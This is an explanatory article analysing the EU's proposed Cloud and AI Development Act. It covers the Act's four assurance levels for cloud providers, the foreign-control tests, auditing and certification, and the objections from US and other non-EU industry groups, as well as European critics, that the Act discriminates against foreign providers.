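# Objections that the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act discriminates against foreign cloud providers

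## The proposed Act, the European cloud market and the objectors

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), a regulation, on 3 June 2026. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, decide on it as equals, according to the Parliament's official summary of the file, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. The Commission wants more data centres in the EU and less dependence on cloud companies from third countries (those outside the EU). To reduce that dependence, it would have public bodies choose cloud services partly by how well they resist foreign control. The United States government and trade associations representing foreign technology companies object that such rules would close part of the market for public contracts. Some explicitly call the Act discriminatory.

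In *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing of 18 November, Tristan Marcelin wrote that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, "mostly non-EU", worry about access to the EU cloud market and consider the proposal discriminatory.

### What a cloud service is and who sells it

Cloud computing means renting storage, processing power or finished programs from a provider's data centres over a network, on demand and for as long as they are needed. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, classifies cloud services by what the customer gets, and the European Parliamentary Research Service uses the same scheme. An infrastructure service provides processing, storage or networking, such as a virtual machine on which the customer installs its own operating system. A platform service, such as Microsoft's Azure App Service, provides tools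 for building and running the customer's own applications. An application service provides ready-made software, such as an office suite or a videoconferencing program. A ministry can use all three without owning a server, and the more it uses ready-made services, the more of its daily work depends on the provider's software as well as its machines.

Governments buy cloud services for much the same reasons as companies do. Owning the equipment means paying for it up front, maintaining it and guessing how much to buy. Artificial intelligence adds another reason, because training a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, takes high-performance computing that few organisations own, although a small model can run on an ordinary computer once trained. Markeviciute, who criticises the proposal in *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception*, points out that public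 bodies in the EU have so far been free to choose a provider based on price, quality and their own needs, within the rules on data management.

Most cloud services bought in the EU come from foreign providers. EU providers' share of the market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered since, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Three non-EU hyperscalers (very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold over 70% of the European market. The largest European providers, including the software maker SAP and the telephone company Deutsche Telekom, hold around 2% each, according to Chambers' legal guide *Information Technology 2026* (2026).

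The Commission describes the market as growing significantly, so European providers' sales may have risen even as their share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Sales rose if the whole market grew by more than about 93% over that period, since 29 divided by 15 is 1.93. The figures show that European companies lost ground to faster-growing rivals, but they don't show why. Customers may have preferred the American services, or they may have found it too costly to leave them.

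The Commission worries less about lost sales than about the risks of depending on a few foreign companies. It warns that a non-EU country may apply its law beyond its borders to compel a provider to hand over data in ways that conflict with EU data protection and fundamental rights, and that a decision made abroad may interrupt a service that European users rely on. Keeping servers in Frankfurt or Dublin removes neither danger, because a foreign provider still answers to its own government.

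The Commission's goal in response is usually called digital sovereignty. Its Joint Research Centre defines this as the EU's capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain" while staying open and connected to global networks, a definition quoted by the European Parliamentary Research Service. It covers people's rights and skills, competitive markets, secure infrastructure and data, and governance. Supporters of the Act can cite the independence and opponents the openness, and the definition does not specify how much of one to give up for the other. Companies also sell "sovereign cloud" services, which they design or market as staying under the customer's own jurisdiction and control.

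### What the Commission proposed

The idea for the Act goes back to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, urged the EU to keep a foothold in technologies where control matters and to build more of its own computing capacity. The Commission published the bill as part of a "tech sovereignty package", alongside a second Chips Act, a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for digital technology in the energy sector. It chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, because it feared that 27 governments would otherwise each write their own definition of a sovereign cloud.

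The Act's main provisions are in three of its five titles. Title II, on research and innovation, sets up a Cloud Leadership Initiative and an AI Leadership Initiative, requires each member state to adopt a national cloud and AI strategy within a year, and lets the Commission select "frontier AI priority projects" for help with computing resources.

Title III covers data centres. The Commission aims to triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years. Member states would designate acceleration zones, where developers would get a permit decision within 12 months, and the Commission could designate individual projects as strategic, giving them the same fast track. Markeviciute doubts that governments can fit the zones into local planning in the six months the Act allows, and notes that construction already has to wait for a small number of specialised builders. These objections are about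 whether the plan will work, and European developers could raise them as readily as American ones.

The objections stem from Title IV, on "autonomy and adoption". It would create four assurance levels, which rate a cloud service's protection from foreign interference, and oblige governments to assess which of their activities need a service from the upper part of the scale. Contracting authorities, the public bodies that buy under EU procurement law, would have to follow those assessments when buying cloud services. They would also have to apply criteria of "EU added value", which reward tenders for using or strengthening European technology and supply chains. Milder provisions in the same title would let public bodies share idle computing capacity through a "EuroCloud Federation" or buy jointly through the Commission, and would require them to encourage open-source software.

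The Commission argues that no existing law does this. The Data Act makes it easier to switch cloud providers but does not create new European ones. The Digital Markets Act governs the conduct of the largest digital platforms, whatever their origin, and aims to keep competition between them and their rivals fair. In November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Amazon Web Services should come under that Act, as Chambers notes, but by June 2026 it had designated no cloud provider. Cybersecurity certification covers technical defences but not who owns the company. The general procurement directives set out principles for tenders of every kind, and the Commission considers them too broad for a problem specific to the cloud.

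### The objectors

Most of the criticism from abroad came within two weeks of publication, some of it on the same day. The early statements are therefore interested parties' first reactions to a long legal text. They contain more assertion than evidence, but they show clearly who objects and to what.

- CCIA Europe is the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade body for technology companies. It made the bluntest attack, under the heading CCIA Europe's *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026), and says that the Act excludes trusted providers because of where they have their headquarters and how they organise themselves.
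- The Business Software Alliance speaks for the makers of enterprise software worldwide. BSA (2026) objects to limits on market access that depend on ownership and control "rather than objective security outcomes", to requirements to keep data in the EU, and to the Commission's broad powers to tighten the rules later.
- The American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union represents American business in Europe. In AmCham EU's *Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) its chief executive, Malte Lohan, calls an origin-based approach "too blunt" for a global market.
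- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in Washington, represents American business at large. Three of its officials, Heiber, Torres and Bradley (2026), write that the Act "effectively ring-fences EU public procurement around provider nationality" for the benefit of national champions.
- The Tech Council of Australia, the Canada EU Trade and Investment Association and the Japan Association of New Economy joined CCIA Europe in a letter to the EU's telecommunications ministers on 8 June, CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026). They object to conditions on companies with headquarters, owners or controllers outside the EU. The letter also claims to speak for British companies, though none of its four signatories is a British association.
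- The United States government made the complaint its own in a cable of 23 November. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law under which US authorities can demand data from American providers wherever it is stored, and cited the proposed Act among measures that exclude US companies, as The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026) relates from a Reuters report.

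Hardly any of the objections concern research funding or data centres. A policy manager at CCIA Europe calls the ambition to triple data centre capacity "the right one" and says the way to reach it is to attract investment. BSA supports the aim of a stronger European cloud and AI industry. Heiber and colleagues warn against "market-distorting subsidies", which might apply to the research provisions, but their argument is about procurement.

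AmCham EU accepts as legitimate the concerns about relying on a few providers and about outsiders disrupting a service, and BSA says the Commission is right to address strategic dependencies. But the objectors reject using a company's ownership, headquarters or supply chain to measure the risk. AmCham EU would instead define sovereignty by outcomes, such as secure technology, customer choice and safeguards against undue interference, and would let any provider that delivers them qualify. The disagreement depends on whether, in fact and in law, a provider under foreign control can give a safeguard that its home government cannot override. If such a safeguard is possible, an ownership test shuts out some safe providers without improving security, but otherwise ownership is part of the outcome that AmCham EU wants to measure.

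Heiber and colleagues ask for consultation "from the outset and not as an afterthought", which suggests they think it came too late. The Commission consulted more than this implies. Its public consultation in 2025 drew 436 responses. It also held a roundtable with the American Chamber of Commerce and discussed the options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, partly to assess the effects outside the EU. These steps don't show how much weight the Commission gave to the views it heard.

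### Support and criticism inside the EU

The division between European supporters and foreign opponents is only approximate. In *Cloud AI Development Act*, the German digital industry association Bitkom welcomes the proposal but wants the levels to depend on the sensitivity of each use and the market to be open to trusted partners, which brings it closer to the foreign position. EUDCA, the association of European data centre operators, praises the measures on national strategies and planning, which hardly anyone abroad opposes. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish member of the European Parliament cited by Markeviciute, would strengthen sovereignty where national security is at stake and leave less sensitive areas open to foreign investment.

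Other Europeans think the Act is too weak. The German software company Nextcloud wants the Act's rules to extend to the private sector. Lauwereys (2026), in *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*, reports that CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, warned on 1 July that the Act would increase dependence on American technology because most independent European providers could not meet its conditions. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report for the think tank Open Future, similarly expect the sovereignty rules to preserve the status quo. The Act might close one part of the market to American companies and entrench them in another, if its strictest levels cover little and its lower ones leave the present suppliers in place.

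### Three meanings of "discriminate"

Much of the argument runs past itself because the word "discriminatory" stands for three different charges, and each needs its own kind of proof.

A rule discriminates on its face when its wording sets foreigners apart, so the text alone can prove it. But people can still dispute who counts as a foreigner. If an American company sets up a subsidiary in Germany, the subsidiary is a German company, but its American parent controls it. A rule against foreign control would cover the subsidiary, while a rule against foreign nationality, strictly read, would not. This is why the Commission can tell Lauwereys that sovereignty does not depend on a provider's nationality, yet the signatories of CCIA's joint letter feel that they have had no answer, because they object to tests of ownership and control as well as of headquarters.

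A rule can discriminate in effect without mentioning foreigners. Suppose that a tender requires every engineer with access to the system to work inside the EU. The condition is the same for all bidders, but a company with support staff in Seattle and Bangalore must reorganise to meet it, while a Lyon company whose staff all work in France need do nothing. Proving this kind of discrimination requires evidence of who can comply and at what cost. AmCham EU makes roughly this charge when it says that the Act risks discriminating against providers with global supply chains, including European ones. CISPE's warning complicates the charge, because if most independent European providers also fail the conditions, the burden does not divide neatly between foreign and European companies.

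The third objection is that the Act would break the EU's legal commitments to its trading partners. The main commitment in this field is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement (GPA), which opens public contracts among its parties. Whether the Act would breach the GPA depends on what the EU promised, to whom and with what exceptions. The joint letter invokes "non-discrimination, proportionality, and openness to key trade partners" but cites no treaty. The European Commission describes its framework as "non-discriminatory" and fully consistent with the EU's international commitments, and says it will secure access for companies from partner countries that meet the required levels.

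A rule that explicitly treats foreign companies differently may still be lawful if the EU has made no relevant commitment to their country or if an exception applies. A neutrally worded rule may break a treaty if it works to keep a partner's companies out. An American provider that loses a contract because of its ownership can object that the rule's wording discriminates against it, but it may or may not have a case under trade law.

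## How the four assurance levels sort providers by foreign control

Whether the Act discriminates on its face depends mainly on the criteria in Annex II. Under Article 16, every cloud provider that wants to sell to public bodies or EU institutions would have to meet the criteria for one of four assurance levels. Level 1 is the minimum, and buyers with sensitive work would need a higher one. Foreign-owned companies could in principle reach levels 1 and 2, but at level 3 the Act would begin to exclude them because of who controls them.

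### What counts as control

Article 2 takes its definition of control from Regulation (EU) 2021/697, which set up the European Defence Fund, an EU programme for military research. The regulation defines control as "the ability to exercise a decisive influence on a legal entity", either directly or through intermediate companies. An owner with this ability has control even if it has never used it. If an American corporation owns a Dutch holding company that owns a German cloud provider, the American corporation controls the German provider through the holding company.

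The definition sets no percentage of shares at which control begins, so auditors would have to judge control using the list of evidence in Annex III of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). They would ask for the address of the global headquarters and for every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, up to the ultimate owners. The 5% figure only determines which owners a provider must disclose, and a shareholder with 6% may have no influence. Auditors would also look for vetoes, rights to appoint directors, loans that leave the provider dependent on its lender, and very long supply contracts that come with other ties. A provider with mostly European shareholders could therefore count as foreign-controlled if an American lender or supplier has enough power over it.

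The criteria refer to control by a third country or by "a legal entity established in a third-country", and a private person is neither. Read literally, they would treat a Belgian cloud company as foreign-controlled if an American corporation owned it, but not if an individual American did. This is probably an oversight, since an American court can give orders to a shareholder in Texas as easily as to a corporation there.

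### What each level requires

Annex II covers software but expressly leaves out hardware, so a provider could fill its data centres with American chips and still qualify for any level. These are the main criteria:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign control | Allowed, unless the controlling country requires early reports of software flaws | Allowed, if safeguards prevent interference | Barred, except for countries that the Commission approves | Barred |
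| Established in the EU | Provider | Provider and subcontractors | Provider and subcontractors | Provider and subcontractors |
| Equipment | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the buyer requires otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Sensitive data always in the EU |
| Staff | No rule | In the EU; EU citizens if the buyer needs them | EU citizens working in the EU | As level 3 |
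| Technical support | May come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Only from inside the EU | Only from inside the EU, by EU residents and companies free of foreign control | As level 3 |
| Which subcontractors count | Those with a direct contract | Those with a direct contract | Those with a direct contract that may need classified or sensitive information | As level 3 |
| Software | No separate rule | List of all components; no remote interference; audits of security-relevant foreign code; a plan for replacing foreign software | As level 2 | As level 3, and no foreign control over the software's development |
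| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | Certificate of grade "substantial" | Certificate of grade "substantial" | Certificate of grade "high" |

Foreign control matters even at level 1, in one narrow way. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its controlling country has no law or practice obliging it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before attackers are known to have used them. A government that learns of a flaw early can use it to break in. Annex II names no country, but China has had a rule of this kind since 2021. Because a company cannot change its home country's law, a Chinese-owned provider might fail level 1 and be excluded from the whole public market. US hyperscalers, by contrast, "generally have offers" that meet level 1, according to the Commission's impact assessment, as quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers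 of cloud services to double market share*.

Level 2 still allows a foreign owner, but the provider must prove that the owner does not restrict the service or the resources behind it, and that no outsider can access customer data or interrupt or degrade the service. The provider must also be free to ignore foreign sanctions that neither EU law nor a member state's law supports. If the United States sanctioned a European judge, for example, the provider would have to be able to keep the judge's account open. Data generated by using the service may not be used to train an AI system that a foreign company operates. Warso and Irion point out that this ban does not clearly cover all customer data, such as the documents a ministry stores, and does not stop a provider from training its own systems inside the EU.

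At level 3, the provider and the relevant subcontractors must not be under foreign control. The only exception is for companies from countries that the Commission has approved under Article 18. These companies would need the same safeguards as at level 2 and would also have to allow reasonable access to their code. A foreign-owned company can therefore reach level 2 through its own efforts, but whether it can reach level 3 depends first on its home country's laws.

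Annex II mistakenly refers to an approval "under Article 19", which covers self-assessment and gives the Commission no power to approve a country. Annex III repeats the error and also instructs auditors to ask every foreign-controlled provider for proof of such an approval, without limiting the request to level 3. If auditors applied this literally, level 2 would also be closed to companies from countries without an approval. They probably would not, since Annex III is only indicative and Annex II sets no such condition for level 2, but foreign providers have good reason to ask for a correction.

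Level 4 removes the exception for approved countries. According to *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, the provider must also keep effective control over all its software components and show that no foreign company controls their design, development, maintenance or evolution. *Beyond the headlines* (2026), by the public affairs consultancy FleishmanHillard, reports an argument that no provider can reach level 4 without also controlling the chips, or "silicon layer". Most of that argument fails because hardware is excluded. Some of it may still hold, because auditors would examine changes to firmware, the code built into a device, and a chip's maker usually writes its firmware.

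### Self-assessment, audit and recognition

For level 1, a provider would assess itself. Under Article 19, it would issue and publish an "EU statement of conformity", take responsibility for its accuracy, and then send it with the supporting evidence to the authority in the country of its main establishment. Small and medium-sized companies would skip that last step, and their statements would count throughout the EU immediately. A hyperscaler could not use this exemption through a small subsidiary, because the EU's definition of a small company counts the parent's staff and turnover.

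Levels 2 to 4 require an independent audit, which the provider pays for. Article 20 lets the provider choose the auditor but sets conditions meant to keep the auditor independent. The fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may not have sold the provider related services in the year before the audit, may not sell it any in the year after, and may not have audited it under the Act in the previous ten years. Providers would submit the audit for review every year. A service that fails any criterion of a lower level cannot obtain a higher one, so a company cannot make up for foreign ownership with strengths elsewhere, such as better encryption.

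These auditors would make the hardest judgements in the scheme, including whether a minority shareholder has decisive influence and whether a parent company can access its subsidiary's data. Cybersecurity firms know how to test access controls, but deciding whether a foreign court's order would bind a subsidiary is legal work, and two competent firms might reach different conclusions about the same provider.

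After a positive audit, Article 17 gives the national authority 60 days to examine the evidence, which it can suspend while it waits for more. If it approves, the other member states' authorities have another 60 days to object. An authority that remains dissatisfied can take the case to the Commission, which issues a binding decision. If nobody objects, the service's assurance level applies in all 27 member states.

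The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, warns that because the Act leaves enforcement to member states, hyperscalers could win contracts in the more lenient ones. Lenient recognition decisions would affect contracts beyond a single country. Microsoft and Google run much of their European business from Ireland, and Amazon Web Services from Luxembourg, so two small countries might handle the most disputed applications for the whole EU. The main protection against a lax decision is the other authorities' right to object. *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026), by the European cloud providers' association CISPE, demands that other countries be able to challenge a recognition, which Article 17 already allows before the decision becomes final. CISPE also wants this right for rival companies, which Article 17 does not give them.

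The criteria may also change. Article 16 requires the Commission to review Annexes II and III at least every 18 months and lets it amend them by delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can veto. A company might spend heavily on reaching level 2 and find two years later that the requirements are different. European and foreign companies both face that risk, but a foreign-owned company has more to lose from a small change in the wording on control.

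### Three providers on one scale

Suppose a justice ministry wants a cloud service for court files and three companies are interested. The first is Dutch-owned and has its own data centres. It runs mostly open-source software, but uses one American program to divide its servers into virtual machines. The second is the Irish subsidiary of an American hyperscaler. The third is a venture owned by an Italian defence group, and it runs an American hyperscaler's cloud software under licence, on its own machines and with its own employees.

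All three can reach level 1 if they keep the equipment and the files in the EU. The Irish subsidiary can still use engineers in India for technical support, as long as it traces and governs what they do. Only the Irish subsidiary has to make the guarantee about vulnerability reports, because it is the only one of the three that a foreign company controls.

To reach level 2, the Irish subsidiary has to bring all support for the service into the EU and persuade an auditor that its parent cannot interfere. Annex III requires the provider to be "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a request for data or an order to disrupt the service. The subsidiary can meet the technical part by keeping the encryption keys where the parent's staff cannot reach them. The legal part is harder because the parent can dismiss the subsidiary's directors, and the CLOUD Act may oblige the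 parent to hand over the files. The result therefore depends on how strictly the auditor interprets "legally".

The Dutch and Italian companies have no foreign parent to isolate themselves from, but they do not automatically qualify for level 2 either. Both use American software, so they must block any remote feature that could disrupt it, arrange source code audits of its security-relevant parts, and prepare to replace it. The American owner of the code has to cooperate. An Italian defence group negotiating a large licence can probably insist on that, but the Dutch company, one small customer among thousands, may not be able to. It would then have to find another program or give up level 2. The hyperscaler's subsidiary has an advantage over the Dutch company on this one criterion because it can ask its own parent to open the code.

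At level 3, the Irish subsidiary does not qualify unless the Commission approves the United States. The Dutch company can still qualify, but everyone who works on the service must be an EU citizen, which would exclude an Indian engineer even after ten years of living in Eindhoven. The Italian venture can still qualify too, provided that its licence does not give the American supplier decisive influence. A note in Annex III says that joint ventures between an EU company and a foreign one "can qualify for this level". The note does not name the level, but it follows a passage about foreign software at level 3. The venture might qualify if the American partner had a small shareholding and no vetoes. If the partner could block the budget, it would probably have control.

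The Italian venture fails level 4 because the American licensor decides how the software develops. The Dutch company also fails until it replaces its American program. Open-source software might solve the problem, but American foundations oversee several of the projects that clouds commonly run on. Annex II counts the ability to "materially influence" a component's technical evolution as effective control, but leaves unclear whether the legal right to copy the code and develop it separately is enough to escape that influence. The Dutch company could perhaps reach level 4 at considerable cost, while the Irish subsidiary could reach it only if its parent sold it.

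### Headquarters, structure and nationality

CCIA Europe, a trade association, says that non-EU vendors could not meet the sovereignty levels "by default" and that no international provider could satisfy the framework. This is not true of all four levels. The Irish subsidiary passes level 1 with little trouble and can compete for level 2. In its impact assessment, the Commission expects non-European companies to be eligible for level 2 if they show that no third country interferes. The Centre for European Reform (2026), a think tank, also concludes that foreign firms can qualify for at least some levels. CCIA Europe's description of levels 3 and 4 as "closed-market requirements" is much better supported.

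The Commission has practically conceded the point about levels 3 and 4. Its impact assessment, as quoted by Agence Europe, found that the requirements would exclude providers "whose parent company is established outside the Union" from both levels. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of the bill, said at its presentation that "only European companies can qualify" for level 4, and that the CLOUD Act makes level 3 very difficult for American companies to reach.

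CCIA Europe is less exact when it attributes the exclusion to headquarters and organisational structure. Auditors would collect the headquarters address as evidence, but Annex III does not list it among the elements they should weigh in deciding who has control. This usually makes no difference to the result, since a company with its headquarters in Seattle is a foreign legal entity and controls its European subsidiaries. It does matter for a provider with its headquarters in Stockholm and an American investment fund as majority owner. That provider fails level 3 because of its structure, or more precisely its chain of control, even though its managers, servers and tax returns are all in Sweden.

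The Commission denied that nationality is the test and, as Lauwereys reported, said that what counts is whether the service's technology was designed, developed and manufactured in Europe. Annex II does not support that description. The Italian venture uses technology designed in America and can reach level 3. Even if the Irish subsidiary had designed all its software in Dublin, its American parent would still keep it out of that level. The levels leave out hardware, so it doesn't matter where a server was manufactured. The Commission's description fits the Act's separate criterion of EU added value much better, but that criterion gives points to a tender and does not decide who may bid.

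Levels 3 and 4 require staff to be EU citizens, and Annex III suggests that "personnel" could include everyone with management control of the provider. If so, a French cloud company might lose level 3 by appointing a Canadian chief executive. The rule applies to European and American companies alike, though it is a greater burden on those that recruit engineers from around the world.

Lawyers and economists disagree about how to describe the system. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an international law firm's summary, calls it risk-based and procurement-driven "rather than excluding non-EU providers". ICLE's *Europe’s Sovereignty Stack*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, grants that the Act is formally risk-based but argues that its highest levels confuse sovereignty with insulation from foreign law, ownership and supply chains. Both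 are partly right. Governments would assess risk when deciding which activities need level 3, so the amount of exclusion depends on risk. But the ownership rule then applies regardless of how risky a particular company is, so an American-controlled provider fails level 3 even if its safeguards are excellent. In that sense, levels 3 and 4 treat foreign-controlled companies differently on their face, and the Commission has to justify the difference rather than deny it.

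### The hyperscalers' sovereign offers

How much American companies lose from exclusion at level 3 depends partly on how they fare at level 2, and the Act is inconsistent on that point. Hyperscalers already sell sovereign clouds. Amazon's, for instance, operates from Brandenburg through German companies that Amazon owns. In recital 48, part of the explanatory preamble in the text that the Council of the European Union circulated, the Commission writes that such tailored versions "do not address the core sovereignty issues" because foreign laws can still reach the data and the service can still be degraded or disrupted.

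Yet at level 2 a foreign-controlled provider may try to prove that nobody can reach the data or disrupt the service. If recital 48 is right about every such offer, no honest auditor could grant level 2 to any of them, and the Irish subsidiary would fail one level earlier than Annex II implies. An auditor who does grant it has found the recital wrong about at least one company. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret unclear articles, so a rival could cite recital 48 to challenge a hyperscaler's recognition. Warso and Irion interpret the criteria themselves as allowing "sovereign cloud" arrangements involving US hyperscalers at level 2. That seems the more natural reading, since a rule about safeguards for foreign-controlled companies would be pointless if none could comply.

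CISPE considers this openness a defect. It says that "almost any vendor" could meet levels 1 and 2, and that nobody should call services at those levels sovereign because the label would mislead buyers. This criticism is fair for level 1, which has no independent audit and lets support staff work outside the EU. But level 2 is far more demanding than CISPE suggests, because it requires source code audits and bars foreign interference.

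### The European complaints

In June, CISPE called the definition of level 3 "robust", but in July it warned that most independent European providers could not qualify. That warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that almost any vendor can meet the lower levels, unless the warning is only about levels 3 and 4. In that case, European companies would share levels 1 and 2 with larger and often cheaper hyperscalers, and few of them could qualify for the levels where the hyperscalers are absent.

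The text of Annex II makes that outcome plausible. An independent provider of any size pays for the audit and its yearly review, and the relief for small companies ends at level 1. It needs EU citizens for every job on the service. Foreign software is the biggest obstacle. The provider needs a tested plan for replacing it, and at level 4 it cannot have any foreign-controlled software. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), European telephone companies that entered the cloud business mostly became "de facto resellers" of American providers. Such resellers would have to rebuild their services to reach level 4.

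IAPP's *Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, describes how governments might end up publicly committed to an autonomy they cannot enforce if the upper levels apply before enough services can meet them. Governments might then classify more of their work as suitable for level 2 and keep their American suppliers, which is what CISPE means by more dependence. The Act could avoid this by giving providers time to prepare, but that would help only providers that have a suitable service to sell by the end of that time.

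CISPE's warning weakens the claim that the Act simply hands contracts to European companies, but the Act still treats foreign-controlled providers differently. A European provider that fails level 3 can change what disqualified it, such as its software or staff. The Irish subsidiary fails because of its parent, so it could qualify only if the company were sold or the Commission made a decision about the United States.

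CISPE also sees a "dangerous backdoor" in the paragraphs that define subcontractors. In its example, a European reseller meets all the criteria and holds the contract, but a foreign-controlled company with no direct access to sensitive data supplies the actual service. The definition for levels 3 and 4 covers only subcontractors that may need access to classified or sensitive information, so the rules on establishment and foreign control do not apply to the foreign company. The reseller could obtain level 3 for what is essentially an American service.

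CISPE is right that the definition leaves a gap, but it probably overstates how much could pass through, especially at level 4, because other criteria narrow the gap. Suppose that the Italian venture stored encrypted court files in an American company's data centre and kept the keys itself. The American company could argue that it never needs access to the information. But it could still switch off the machines, and the auditor's evidence list for data location requires that outsiders who do not meet the criteria be unable to make customer data unavailable. Technical support at level 3 must also come from companies free of foreign control, all the way down the chain of outsourcing. At level 4, the rule on software would catch most resold American services. The remaining problem is the reliance on an indicative list of evidence where there should be a binding criterion.

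The gap is smaller at level 2 than CISPE suggests, because the definition at that level has no condition about sensitive information and so covers every subcontractor with a direct contract. A foreign company can fall outside it only by placing another company between itself and the provider, and that company would have to be established in the EU and meet the criteria.

Joint ventures are another possible way in for American technology, and the drafters seem to have left this one open on purpose. Critics of American dominance see such a venture as preserving Europe's dependence on American engineers under a European name. It lets a hyperscaler earn money from customers who would otherwise have to avoid the company. It also gives the Commission a partial answer to the charge of discrimination, since level 3 allows American technology but not American control. An American company may reasonably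 reply that market access should not require handing its business to a European partner.

The same worry had come up over a €180 million tender for sovereign cloud services that the Commission opened in late 2025. The Commission used a score to compare how sovereign the bidders were. According to heise online's *Sharp criticism of the EU framework for cloud sovereignty*, CISPE feared that European providers would score below American hyperscalers, because a company that failed on ownership and control could make up points by investing or taking part in EU programmes. CISPE preferred the strictest label of Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative, which requires complete European control. In TechRadar's *EU efforts to reduce reliance on US hyperscalers under fire*, an EU spokesperson defended the tender as clear and transparent and said it created "a level playing field".

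Article 20 avoids that weakness by requiring a provider to meet every criterion, including the one on control. This requirement helps CISPE's members against American rivals at level 3, but it also hurts any member that misses a single criterion, because members can no longer offset American software with European ownership.

### The unfinished dispute over cloud certificates

Governments and companies had argued over almost the same ownership rules for years before the Act. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 made EU-wide security certificates possible, and ENISA began work that year on a certification scheme for cloud services, the EUCS. Some drafts would have reserved the highest grade for providers with headquarters in the EU and protection from foreign law. France, whose national scheme SecNumCloud has similar rules, wanted this. The Netherlands, several other governments and the American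 technology industry opposed it. A 2024 draft dropped the ownership rules, and the Commission has still not adopted the scheme, as a footnote in its impact assessment states.

The Act separates technical security from ownership, which the EUCS drafts had mixed. Certificates would cover security, and the other criteria in Annex II would cover ownership. Parliament and the national governments would vote on those criteria openly as legislation, which is a better place for a political decision than a technical scheme. But the EUCS dispute can return through the certificates, because levels 2 and 3 require a "substantial" certificate and level 4 requires a "high" one, and no EU scheme exists for issuing them.

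Until there is a European certification scheme, national schemes "shall apply, where they exist" under Annex II. In France that could mean SecNumCloud, which caps the shares that companies from outside the EU may hold in a provider. A hyperscaler's French subsidiary might then fail level 2 because of its ownership, even though level 2 itself allows foreign owners. The same company's Irish subsidiary could qualify by meeting the highest standards available. Annex III also accepts certificates based on a European technical specification that grew out of the EUCS work, which offers a way around this problem. But Annex III is only indicative, so a French authority could still insist on SecNumCloud.

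## Foreign access laws and the route for approved countries

At level 3, an American-owned provider fails regardless of its safeguards, unless the Commission has approved the United States. The Commission can justify this rule only if foreign governments can use the companies they govern to reach data or stop a service, and only a change of owner can prevent this. Microsoft has conceded the first point under oath, so most of the argument is about whether other safeguards would be enough.

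### The risks that the Commission lists

In recital 50 of its proposal, the European Commission describes three kinds of danger in depending on a few foreign-controlled providers. The first is misuse, which includes sabotage and remote control of a system. The second is access to information, which includes espionage and leaks of technology. The third is "dependency vulnerabilities", which are ways to put pressure on Europe, such as embargoes, sanctions, monopoly prices or the cost of switching to another provider.

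Some of these dangers have little to do with who owns the provider. Spies can break into a French-owned cloud, and a European monopolist could overcharge a ministry as easily as an American one. Ownership matters most when a foreign government can lawfully give orders to the company running the service. The company must then either disobey its own government or break its promise to the customer, who may never find out. The Commission's two main worries, forced disclosure and interrupted service, both involve such orders.

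The Commission argues that earlier remedies were inadequate. It says enforcement of the EU's data protection rules produced "compliance solutions rather than concrete changes". The EU-US Data Privacy Framework lets personal data flow to American companies that sign up to its rules, but it does not protect a ministry whose provider stops the service.

### How a US order reaches data stored in Europe

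In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled that American prosecutors could not use a warrant to obtain emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while that dispute was ongoing. In *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, Senator Olivia Richard (2025) explains that the Act requires a provider to preserve or disclose the communications and records in its possession, custody or control, whether or not they are in the United States.

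Suppose that the justice ministry from the earlier example stores its court files in Frankfurt with the Irish subsidiary of an American hyperscaler. A demand for one of those files would go through these steps:

1. An American prosecutor asks an American judge for a warrant and shows probable cause to believe that the file contains evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction.
2. The prosecutor serves the warrant on the parent company in the United States. No German or Irish court examines it.
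3. The parent works out whether it controls the file, wherever the server is. It probably does if its own engineers can retrieve the file or if it can tell the subsidiary to do so.
4. The parent may challenge the warrant. If it loses, it must deliver the file or face penalties, and a judge can forbid it to tell the ministry.

A US demand for data is harder for a provider to challenge when the customer is in the EU. According to the law firm CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, the CLOUD Act lets a provider ask the court to cancel or change a demand if it reasonably believes that the target is neither an American nor a US resident, and that disclosure risks breaking another country's law. That country must also have a data-sharing agreement with the United States under the Act. The United Kingdom has such an agreement, but the EU doesn't. Kenneth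 Propp writes in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) that talks between Washington and Brussels began in 2019 but have stalled under the second Trump administration. Propp is a former legal counsel at the US Mission to the EU who now advises companies. Without an agreement, older case law still lets a provider ask the judge to weigh the conflict with European law, but the judge may order disclosure anyway.

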